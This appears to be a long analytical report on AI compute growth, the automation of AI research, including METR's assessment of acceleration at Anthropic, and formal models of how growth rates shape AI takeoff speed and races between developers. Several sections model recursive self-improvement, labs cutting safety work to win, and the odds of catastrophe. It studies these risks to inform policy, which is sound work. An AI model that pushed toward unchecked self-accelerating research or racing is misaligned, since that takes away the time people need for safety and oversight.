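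That multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the faster pace continued, the multiplier would contribute far more to research than new chips do. But when measured by the models' final scores, performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback, which much real research doesn't.

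### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

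The main numerical evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the faster rise. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI, but describes this guess as very uncertain.

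Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, and its algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year before the speed-up (both figures are made up). Then g + a was 2.71 before the speed-up. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means doubling that sum to 5.42. Since g hasn't changed, a has to rise from 1.10 to 3.81, which means efficiency has to grow 45-fold a year. For a 1.3-fold speed-up, it would have to grow about sevenfold a year. In the 100-year example, the 45-fold rate shortens the 2.1-year wait to 1.2 years, and the sevenfold rate shortens it to 1.7 years.

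There are good reasons to lean toward the lower part of METR's range. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. The data dashboard Globaia reports that the trend falls to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models. That figure would be better if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

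METR's estimate is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham, who worked on both. AI can double the pace of research while compute and AI use are growing, even if the pace would stop rising once that growth stopped. The data so far fit both a one-time jump and a loop that feeds on itself. According to Globaia, if today's pace held, 2027 would see about two years of progress at the earlier rate, whereas the AI Futures Project's model of a continuing loop gives four to five.

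## How long can exponential growth last, and what if it slows?

Frontier developers probably can't keep multiplying their compute by four or five every year much beyond 2028. Training runs are nearing their maximum useful length, AI capital spending is approaching \$1 trillion a year, chip factories take years to build, and the leading developers' share of the world's chips can't grow past 100%. A slowdown would barely delay milestones that need only a few more years of growth, but it could delay more distant ones by several years or even a decade.

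### Longer training runs

Training runs can't keep getting 1.4 times longer every year, because a run mostly uses the chips and algorithms available when it began. Beyond some length, a shorter run that starts later with better chips and algorithms produces a better model by the same date.

Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at rate r per year, and a training run must finish on a fixed date. A run of d years uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts, d years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to $d\,e^{-rd}$, which is largest when $d = 1/r$. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, r is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI reaches the same median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027, with an interval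 from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length, to under five months with the tenfold yearly gain that Ho estimated in 2026.

If runs stop lengthening and nothing else changes, fivefold annual growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips per run, either by building large clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. Epoch AI notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were both trained across several clusters. A limit on run length also matters only for thresholds that apply to a single run. It doesn't affect cumulative compute, because developers use the chips for other work when a run ends.

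### Money

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of \$1 trillion that year, or almost 1% of world economic output. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar share, 0.9%, and projects 1.3% for 2027 and 1.4% for 2028. The share would rise by more than 40% in 2027 but by less than 10% in 2028. For the United States, the bank projects 2.8% of GDP in 2028, within the 2% to 5% range it gives for past investment peaks. If these projections are right, most of the growth in chip capacity sold in 2028 will have to come from better chips.

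Goldman Sachs has previously predicted a slowdown too early. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the bank expected AI capital spending to grow 36% in 2026 and 17% in 2027. By May, the largest cloud companies were planning for spending growth of around 70% in 2026, about the same as in recent years. The 36% and 70% figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

The cloud companies can't pay for growth like this out of income for much longer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

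So far, lenders have been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly \$50 billion of debt behind a build-out that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than \$9 billion. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on \$30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google provides similar support for the data centers. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on another \$4.5 billion that Broadcom did not support, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt it did.

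Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, which seems right for the next year or two. But the guarantees only transfer the risk to suppliers, and \$50 billion is about 5% of one year's spending.

Larger projects also take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A lab can buy chips in about half a year, but a data center usually takes one to two years and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Some data centers are built faster, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days. OpenAI's budget also doesn't show the slowdown yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend roughly \$50 billion on compute in 2026, which is triple its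 2025 spending, while the estimate started from growth of 2.2 times a year.

### Chips, memory and power

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which connects the two. By Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, memory's share of AI chip component costs had risen to 63%, from 52% in early 2024.

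Processor supply may be the next limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips, and these chips already take up around half of its most advanced capacity, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, last updated in October 2026. AI chip production can therefore double only once more by displacing phone processors and other products. After that, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds and equips new factories, and only ASML makes the lithography machines those factories need.

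Based partly on remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, 80,000 Hours suggests that ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by about 50% a year, so g is about 0.4. This ceiling is uncertain, since trillions of dollars in AI revenue would give ASML and TSMC a strong reason to expand faster.

Electricity is a limit mainly because power plants take time to build. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current chip sales, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more. Developers could afford to pay much more for power. A one-gigawatt data center costs \$38 billion up front and \$0.9 billion a year to operate, by Epoch AI's estimate, so even tripling the electricity price would add little to the total. But building power plants also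 requires permits and skilled workers, which higher prices can't quickly supply.

### The share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute use can grow faster than the world's total as long as there is compute left to take from other users.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last with two firms that start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

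$$s(t) = 0.2 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t.$$

The share would be about 40% after 2.5 years, a little over 80% after five, and 100% after 5.6. Everyone else's compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth.

Firms with 20% of the world's compute can increase their compute at most fivefold by raising their share. At fourfold annual growth, that equals about 14 months of growth. Once they hold all of the world's compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total. In practice their growth would probably slow before then, because the remaining users would have long contracts or be willing to pay more.

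The firms could hold all of the world's compute sooner than in the illustration. Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in world compute is 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, two firms whose compute grows fourfold a year would reach that limit in 3.7 years.

They could instead try to raise the world's growth rate to match their own. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, fourfold growth in compute requires capital spending to triple every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from \$1 trillion in 2027, it would reach \$8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate the whole economy.

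Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if frontier compute growth slows. Companies that stop raising their spending still add chips every year, each generation of chips is better than the last, and developers can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

For example, suppose installed compute has just tripled from 1 unit to 3, as it roughly did in 2025, and spending then stays flat. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and no chips retire, the industry adds 2.7 units in the next year, then 3.6, then 4.9. The stock grows by 90%, 64% and 53% in those three years, and growth gradually falls back toward 35% a year, the rate in $e^{0.3t}$.

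### When the growth rate changes

Let the flow of compute grow at rate $g_1$ until date $t_1$ and at rate $g_2$ after that. For any later date T, cumulative compute is the total from the first period plus the total from the second:

$$C(T) = \frac{c_0}{g_1}\left(e^{g_1 t_1} - 1\right) + \frac{c_0 e^{g_1 t_1}}{g_2}\left(e^{g_2 (T - t_1)} - 1\right).$$

The second period starts from a flow of $c_1 = c_0 e^{g_1 t_1}$. If $C_1$ is the total at the end of the first period, developers still have $Q - C_1$ to perform, and the arrival date is

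$$T = t_1 + \frac{1}{g_2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{g_2 (Q - C_1)}{c_1}\right).$$

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for two years and then at g = 0.3. After two years the flow is 25 times its starting level and developers have performed 14.9 years' worth of compute at the starting pace. A threshold of 100 years of today's flow has 85.1 left, which takes another 2.3 years, so the milestone arrives after 4.3 years instead of 3.2. A threshold of 1,000 years arrives after 10.5 years instead of 4.6. Other rates after the second year give these dates:

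| Annual growth factor after year two | Threshold of 100 years' flow | Threshold of 1,000 years' flow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no slowdown) | 3.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.5 | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 9.0 years |
| 1.35 | 4.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 1 (no further growth) | 5.4 years | 41.4 years |

A slowdown mainly delays distant thresholds. Developers reach any threshold below 14.9 years of today's flow before growth slows, so its date doesn't change. For high thresholds, each further factor of ten adds about 7.7 years instead of 1.4.

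The date of the slowdown can matter more than the growth rate that follows. If fivefold growth lasts three years instead of two, the 1,000-year threshold arrives after 6.9 years instead of 10.5. Raising the later growth factor from 1.35 to 1.5 instead brings the threshold forward by only 1.5 years.

### A slowdown in the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, applies the same idea to AI capabilities. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

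The forecast starts from two regularities:

- From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.
- OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant exponential rate from 2018 to 2025.

The second series is less direct than the first. Whitfill and his co-authors estimated OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them.

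To connect the two trends, let H be the time horizon and suppose it depends only on effective compute, A × c. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises H by γ percent, then H grows at the rate

$$h = \gamma\,(g + a).$$

The forecast assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, which grows in step with the compute used for training. By Jones's equation, a then settles at $\lambda g/\beta$. Substituting this gives

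$$h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

The growth rates of the time horizon (h) and of compute (g) have both been constant. Since λ and β are fixed in the model, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, h is proportional to g, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years would look similar, so the two trends alone can't show that compute caused the horizon to grow. That causal claim comes from the equations, and Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it separately by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should mostly reflect compute.

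The horizon grew approximately as a power law in compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation left after giving each combination its own starting level, and 95% after correcting for models whose size and training data were out of balance. This evidence is limited because it covers only two model families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models.

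For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward.

If compute growth slows, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have if the trend had continued. The delay is longer at 80% because AI can manage only shorter tasks that reliably, so it has more progress left to make when the slowdown begins.

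The paper's estimate of the delay changes under two alternative assumptions. If research also depends on the number of human researchers, and that number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, as the leveling off suggests, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

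### If AI does the research

The forecast treats experimental compute as the only input to research, so adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't speed up discovery in the model. This assumption rules out self-sustaining software progress.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute would not hold back a software explosion, though it describes itself as a rough research note. METR's recent study of Anthropic also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic redacted that analysis.

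The forecast's own equations can show how much the assumption matters. In the version with labor, α is labor's weight in research and compute has the remaining weight, 1 − α. Now suppose AI supplies all the labor, as in Ord's model. The long-run rate of algorithmic progress becomes

$$a = \frac{\lambda g}{\beta - \alpha\lambda}.$$

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, a is 2.6 times g, compared with 0.95 times g when compute is the only input. They also estimate γ at 0.454. If compute growth falls to g = 0.3, the time horizon doubles every 17 months with AI researchers and every 31 months without them.

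At these values, automating research would soften the slowdown considerably, but progress would still depend on compute growth. Progress could sustain itself with fixed compute only if λ/β were about 1.5 or more, and an estimate of 0.95 from one company isn't precise enough to rule that out. The equation also assumes that researchers can substitute for experiments fairly easily. If they can't, AI researchers would help less.

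### The forecast and the results of 2026

Results from 2026 can test the trend that the forecast starts from, but they can't directly test the projected slowdown, which begins around 2028. The starting trend now looks too slow. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before.

Under the proportional model, this acceleration would have required g to be 1.75 times as high, so compute would have had to grow almost 17-fold a year instead of fivefold. There is no sign of this in the data.

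One likely explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. The forecast has no term for how developers divide training compute between methods. Reinforcement learning's share, like a lab's share of the world's chips, can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth is temporary. For that reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

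AI is also ahead of the forecast's schedule. If the 50% horizon doubled every seven months and reached a month of work (about 167 hours) in 2029, it would pass 16 hours around 2027. Frontier models had already passed 16 hours by September 2026. At 80% reliability they could do three-hour tasks, and 80,000 Hours calculates that they would reach month-long tasks in 2028 if the trend since 2024 continued. The milestone that the forecast delays by seven years would then arrive at about the time the slowdown starts, and most of the delay would disappear.

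Part of the recent speed may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is also a problem for the proportional model, under which equal multiples of the horizon require equal multiples of compute.

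The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it changed by less than 10% when the analysis allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts a milestone by only about five months, but if the doubling time rose to 31 months, the shift would be three years.

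It is less clear whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. In that data, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The data covers only four months at one company, but it comes from real work.

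*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newest tests, which included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). If AI still has a long way to go on such work when compute growth slows, the slowdown could delay progress on it by years, even if AI becomes able to do month-long coding tasks on time.

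## How does the growth rate affect a race between two developers?

If two developers' compute grows at the same rate, that rate doesn't affect who reaches a compute threshold first, but it determines how far ahead the winner is. A developer with 1.6 times its rival's compute is at most 19 months ahead at g = 0.3, and at most 3.5 months ahead at fivefold annual growth. Fast growth therefore leaves a leader little time for safety work before its rival catches up.

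### A race without a calendar

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, on which Currie's thesis builds. The model has no growth rate. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth zero to everyone.

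All teams have the same enmity, which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets a value of 1 − enmity with probability s. The runner-up is indifferent when

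$$s - \Delta = s\,(1 - \text{enmity}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{\text{enmity}}.$$

The leader chooses this level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Any higher level would tempt the runner-up to race. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader be completely safe.

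Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in many cases. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a 42% chance of disaster when both teams know both capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows either. A leader reduces its safety precautions when it can see a rival close behind, while a team that knows nothing gains too little from reducing them to justify the risk. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60% even when no team has any information. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

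A lead of 0.3 in this model could be a week or a decade. The model therefore can't show how long a leader could delay its AI to make it safer, or whether a faster-growing industry would be more dangerous. A compute path adds dates, which determine the time available for safety work.

### Racing to accumulate compute

Currie's draft student thesis, dated February 2026, contains two race models. The first takes its scoring rule from Armstrong and colleagues and has no dates either. In the second, two countries compete, and the winner is the first to accumulate a fixed amount of compute Q. Each country spends a constant share of its GDP on compute, and the price of compute falls exponentially. The model uses these symbols:

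- k is the share of GDP that a country spends on compute, and Y is its GDP, which stays constant until the milestone.
- $p_0$ is the price of compute at the start, and w is the rate at which it falls, so the price at date t is $p_0 e^{-wt}$.
- μ is a country's cost factor. It is 1 for the leader and 1.6 for the follower, which pays 1.6 times as much for the same compute.

At date t, a country's spending buys a flow of $kY/(\mu p_0) \times e^{wt}$. This is the familiar exponential, with w in place of g. Setting its integral equal to Q and solving for the date gives

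$$T = \frac{1}{w}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\mu\tau}{k}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{Q\,w\,p_0}{Y}.$$

The quantity $Qp_0/Y$ is the number of years of total GDP that Q would cost at the starting price, and τ is that number multiplied by w.

The thesis sets τ to 0.17 so that the milestone takes around 7 years if a country devotes 2% of GDP to AI and 5 years if it devotes 4%. It doesn't state w, but these times imply it. With τ = 0.17 and μ = 1, the 7-year time requires w = 0.322 and the 5-year time requires w = 0.332. A value of about 0.32 fits both to within a few months. At that value, the price of compute falls 27% a year, so a dollar buys 1.38 times as much each year, between Epoch AI's two estimates of 1.35 and 1.49. At w = 0.32, buying all of Q at the starting price would cost about half a year's GDP.

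Changing w requires recomputing τ. Suppose w rises to 0.40, to match the higher Epoch AI estimate. If τ stays at 0.17, the date for 2% of GDP falls from 7 years to 5.6, but part of that fall occurs because keeping τ fixed unintentionally lowers the threshold Q by a fifth. If Q is held fixed instead, τ rises to 0.21 and the date is 6.1 years.

The parameter w measures only how fast compute gets cheaper, so it should not be set to the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute. Most of that growth comes from rising budgets, which the model already represents through k, so using the fivefold rate would count spending twice. It would also imply impossible budgets. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and a country that started at 2% of GDP and raised its spending that fast would be spending more than its whole GDP in just over three years. A modeler who wants budgets to rise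 should start k at its current level, let it grow, and add its growth rate to w for as long as the growth is plausible.

### Who wins, and by how long

Suppose the leader's flow of compute starts at $c_0$, the follower's starts at $c_0/R$, and both grow at rate $g$. At every date, the leader has used R times as much compute in total as the follower. The leader therefore reaches any compute threshold first, and $g$ does not affect which developer wins. The same holds for any other growth curve the two developers share, including a boom followed by a slump.

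In Currie's model, the follower can overcome its cost disadvantage only by spending more. If the leader spends 2% of GDP, the follower has to spend just over 3.2%, whatever the value of w.

The growth rate does determine how long the follower takes to arrive after the leader. Subtracting one arrival date from the other gives

$$T_F - T_L = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{1 + R\,gQ/c_0}{1 + gQ/c_0}\right) < \frac{\ln R}{g}.$$

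The lead is close to its maximum, $\ln R/g$, whenever the threshold is many years of starting compute. For a threshold of 100 years of the leader's starting flow and R = 1.6, the dates are:

| Annual growth factor | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 100 years | 160 years | 60 years |
| 1.35 | 11.4 years | 13.0 years | 18 months |
| 2.5 | 4.9 years | 5.5 years | 6 months |
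| 5 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |

The maximum lead is the time compute takes to grow by a factor of R, because the follower's flow today equals the leader's flow that long ago. A developer with twice its rival's compute is therefore at most one doubling time ahead, which is 28 months at g = 0.3 and about 5 months at fivefold annual growth.

A lead in time can also be converted into a compute advantage, which is larger when compute grows faster. The AI Futures Project, as Gan reports, estimates that the country in front is between four and eight months ahead of the next one. If compute alone accounted for a six-month lead, the leader would have about 2.2 times its rival's compute at fivefold annual growth, but only 1.16 times at g = 0.3.

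Better algorithms shorten the lead if both developers have them. The maximum lead becomes $\ln R/(g + a)$, where a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. With g = 0.3 and a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a developer with 1.6 times the compute is at most 4 months ahead instead of 19. If the leader can keep its methods secret, its advantage in efficiency multiplies its advantage in compute, so a leader with 1.6 times the compute and algorithms twice as efficient has R = 3.2.

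### What a shorter lead does to safety

A leader with 1.6 times its rival's compute could put 37.5% of it into safety research from the start and still reach the threshold at the same time as its rival, since 62.5% of 1.6 is 1. That share is the same at every growth rate. But if the leader instead races to just below the threshold and then stops to check its work, it can pause for up to 19 months at g = 0.3 and up to 3.5 months at fivefold annual growth.

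Fast compute growth does the most harm to safety work that needs calendar time. A lab can speed up automated tests by running them on more chips, but more chips can't speed up a year-long trial of how people use a model or the passage of a law.

Currie's model includes this effect by letting the benefit of safety spending build up over the years before the milestone. With the thesis's baseline values, the probability of an existential catastrophe is

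$$0.09 + 0.81\,e^{-vT},$$

where v rises with safety spending, though less than in proportion. The 9% is risk that no amount of safety work removes. Suppose a country spends enough on safety to halve the avoidable part in seven years (a made-up rate). The total risk is then 50% if the milestone takes seven years. If the country doubles its spending on compute from 2% to 4% of GDP, so that the milestone arrives after five, the risk rises to 58%. A faster fall in the price of compute would raise the risk in the same way, without anyone deciding to race harder.

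A faster price decline has a less clear effect on the follower's decision to race. To win, the follower must still outspend the leader by a factor of 1.6, but for fewer years, so it gives up less consumption. But there is also less time to make the AI safe, which lowers the value of winning. Either effect could be larger, depending on the other parameters.

The leader moves first in this model and always chooses to deter the follower. It can do this by spending more on compute, which makes the race more expensive for the follower, or by spending more on safety, which gives the follower less reason to fear losing. Currie finds that the leader's compute spending is typically close to the minimum needed to deter the follower. Both kinds of spending can be higher than a single planner would choose, yet the milestone still arrives sooner and with more risk. One policy implication, according to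 the thesis, is that the United States should not sell chips to China, because sales would lower the follower's cost factor.

These results come from numerical solutions to a static game. Each country chooses its spending once and knows everything about the other, and both hold the same beliefs about the danger. In a real race, a follower could raise its budget after seeing the leader's progress, and that would matter more in a ten-year race than in a three-year one.

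### When one developer grows faster

If the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's, the growth rates can decide the winner. The follower's flow catches up after

$$\frac{\ln R}{g_F - g_L}$$

years, and its cumulative total catches up somewhat later. Suppose the leader starts with 1.6 times the compute and grows fourfold a year while the follower grows fivefold. The flows are equal after 2.1 years and the totals after 2.7. By then, each has performed about 31 years' worth of the leader's starting flow. The leader wins the race to any threshold below that amount, and the follower wins above it. With a threshold of 100 years, the follower wins by about six weeks.

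Measured growth rates are too uncertain to predict the winner of a race like this. The 90% interval for compute growth in frontier language models is 4x to 6x per year, which would include both developers' rates. Giving rivals different growth rates is often the most important assumption in a forecaster's model.

Slowing a rival's compute growth may also achieve less than the formula suggests, because the rival can learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Halving the growth rate of the follower's own research capacity raises that time to only 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's ideas raises it to 14.9 months.

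The difference arises because 81% of the follower's initial progress in this model comes from the leader's ideas. Gan derives that percentage from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it. Compute matters much more if the follower relies on its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader, no borrowed ideas and the same six-month lag would need only 4.4 months.

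### When stronger models speed up research

So far, progress has been proportional to accumulated compute. In Gan's takeoff model, compute has diminishing returns and AI helps with its own development. Capability F rises from 0, at an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, at an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It advances at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \varphi(F)\,\big[x\,c(t)\big]^{\lambda}.$$

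Here x is the share of compute that a lab puts into capability research, and λ is the research elasticity, as in Jones's equation. Gan sets λ to 1/2, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The function φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It rises tenfold from the bottom of the capability scale to the top, because stronger models do better research with the same compute.

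Although this looks quite different from a race to accumulate compute, it leads to the same kind of threshold. Dividing both sides by φ(F) puts everything about capability on the left and everything about compute on the right. Gan then integrates from the start to the end of the takeoff:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dF}{\varphi(F)} = \int_0^T \big[x\,c(t)\big]^{\lambda}\,dt.$$

The left side is a fixed number that doesn't depend on compute. Call it Q, since it plays the same role as before. With $c(t) = e^{gt}$ and a constant research share, the right side is $x^\lambda(e^{\lambda gT} - 1)/(\lambda g)$, so

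$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\lambda g\,Q}{x^{\lambda}}\right).$$

This is the arrival formula given earlier, with λg in place of g and $x^\lambda$ in place of the starting flow. The milestone arrives when accumulated research capacity, rather than accumulated compute, reaches a fixed amount. AI's help with research lowers Q, because each further step in capability takes less research, but it doesn't change the exponent.

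In the baseline, half of a lab's compute goes to capability research, compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The takeoff length is an input that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and he sets the scale of φ to match it. Sevilla and co-authors found the six-month doubling time for training compute. Gan applies it to all of a lab's compute, and it happens to match the growth of OpenAI's total capacity from 2023 to 2025.

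The table below shows how the growth rate changes the length of the takeoff when the other parameters stay fixed. The last two columns add a rival that starts on the same day with the same capability but 1.6 times less compute.

| Annual growth factor | Takeoff (months) | Rival's takeoff (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 31.7 | 40.0 | 8 |
| 1.35 (g = 0.3) | 26.7 | 32.5 | 6 |
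| 4 (baseline) | 18.0 | 20.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 19.4 | 2 |

Stopping compute growth entirely lengthens the takeoff by less than a factor of two, whereas in the earlier example it turned 3.2 years into 100. The effect is smaller mainly because a lab has only about 32 months of research to do at its starting pace, which gives growth little time to build up. The elasticity λ also halves the effective growth rate. With λ = 1 and the same 32 months of work, fourfold growth would shorten the takeoff to 13 months instead of 18.

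AI's growing contribution to research shortens the baseline takeoff about as much as compute growth does. The takeoff would last 30 months if models stayed as productive at research as they were at the start, and 32 months if compute didn't grow. AI's help also concentrates progress at the end, so a lab takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point in capability and 3 more to cover the second half.

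The elasticity λ does not affect the maximum lead. A lab with R times the compute has $R^\lambda$ times the research capacity, but that capacity grows only at λg, so λ cancels and the maximum is again $\ln R/g$. The leads in the table are shorter because both labs start the takeoff at the same time. In practice, the lab with more compute would probably have reached the starting point first.

A lab that slows down also loses less time when compute grows quickly. If it halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the baseline takeoff lengthens from 18 months to 22. At g = 0.3, it would lengthen from 27 months to 36. A slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage, and this makes up for more of the delay when growth is fast. For the same reason, a lab that raises its research share gains a smaller head start when growth is fast.

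### Why labs race in this model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competing labs to this takeoff model. Each of three identical labs devotes 5% of its compute to safety, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by about 2.5.

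Delaying by another month gives safety knowledge longer to build up, which reduces the total hazard (a measure of accumulated risk that equals 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%). If all labs had to follow a common rule, the extra month would be worthwhile whenever it cut the hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab would delay only if the month cut the hazard by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference is because delay lowers the lab's odds of winning the prize. A smaller part is because each lab counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the total harm its research does to the three labs.

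| Case | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
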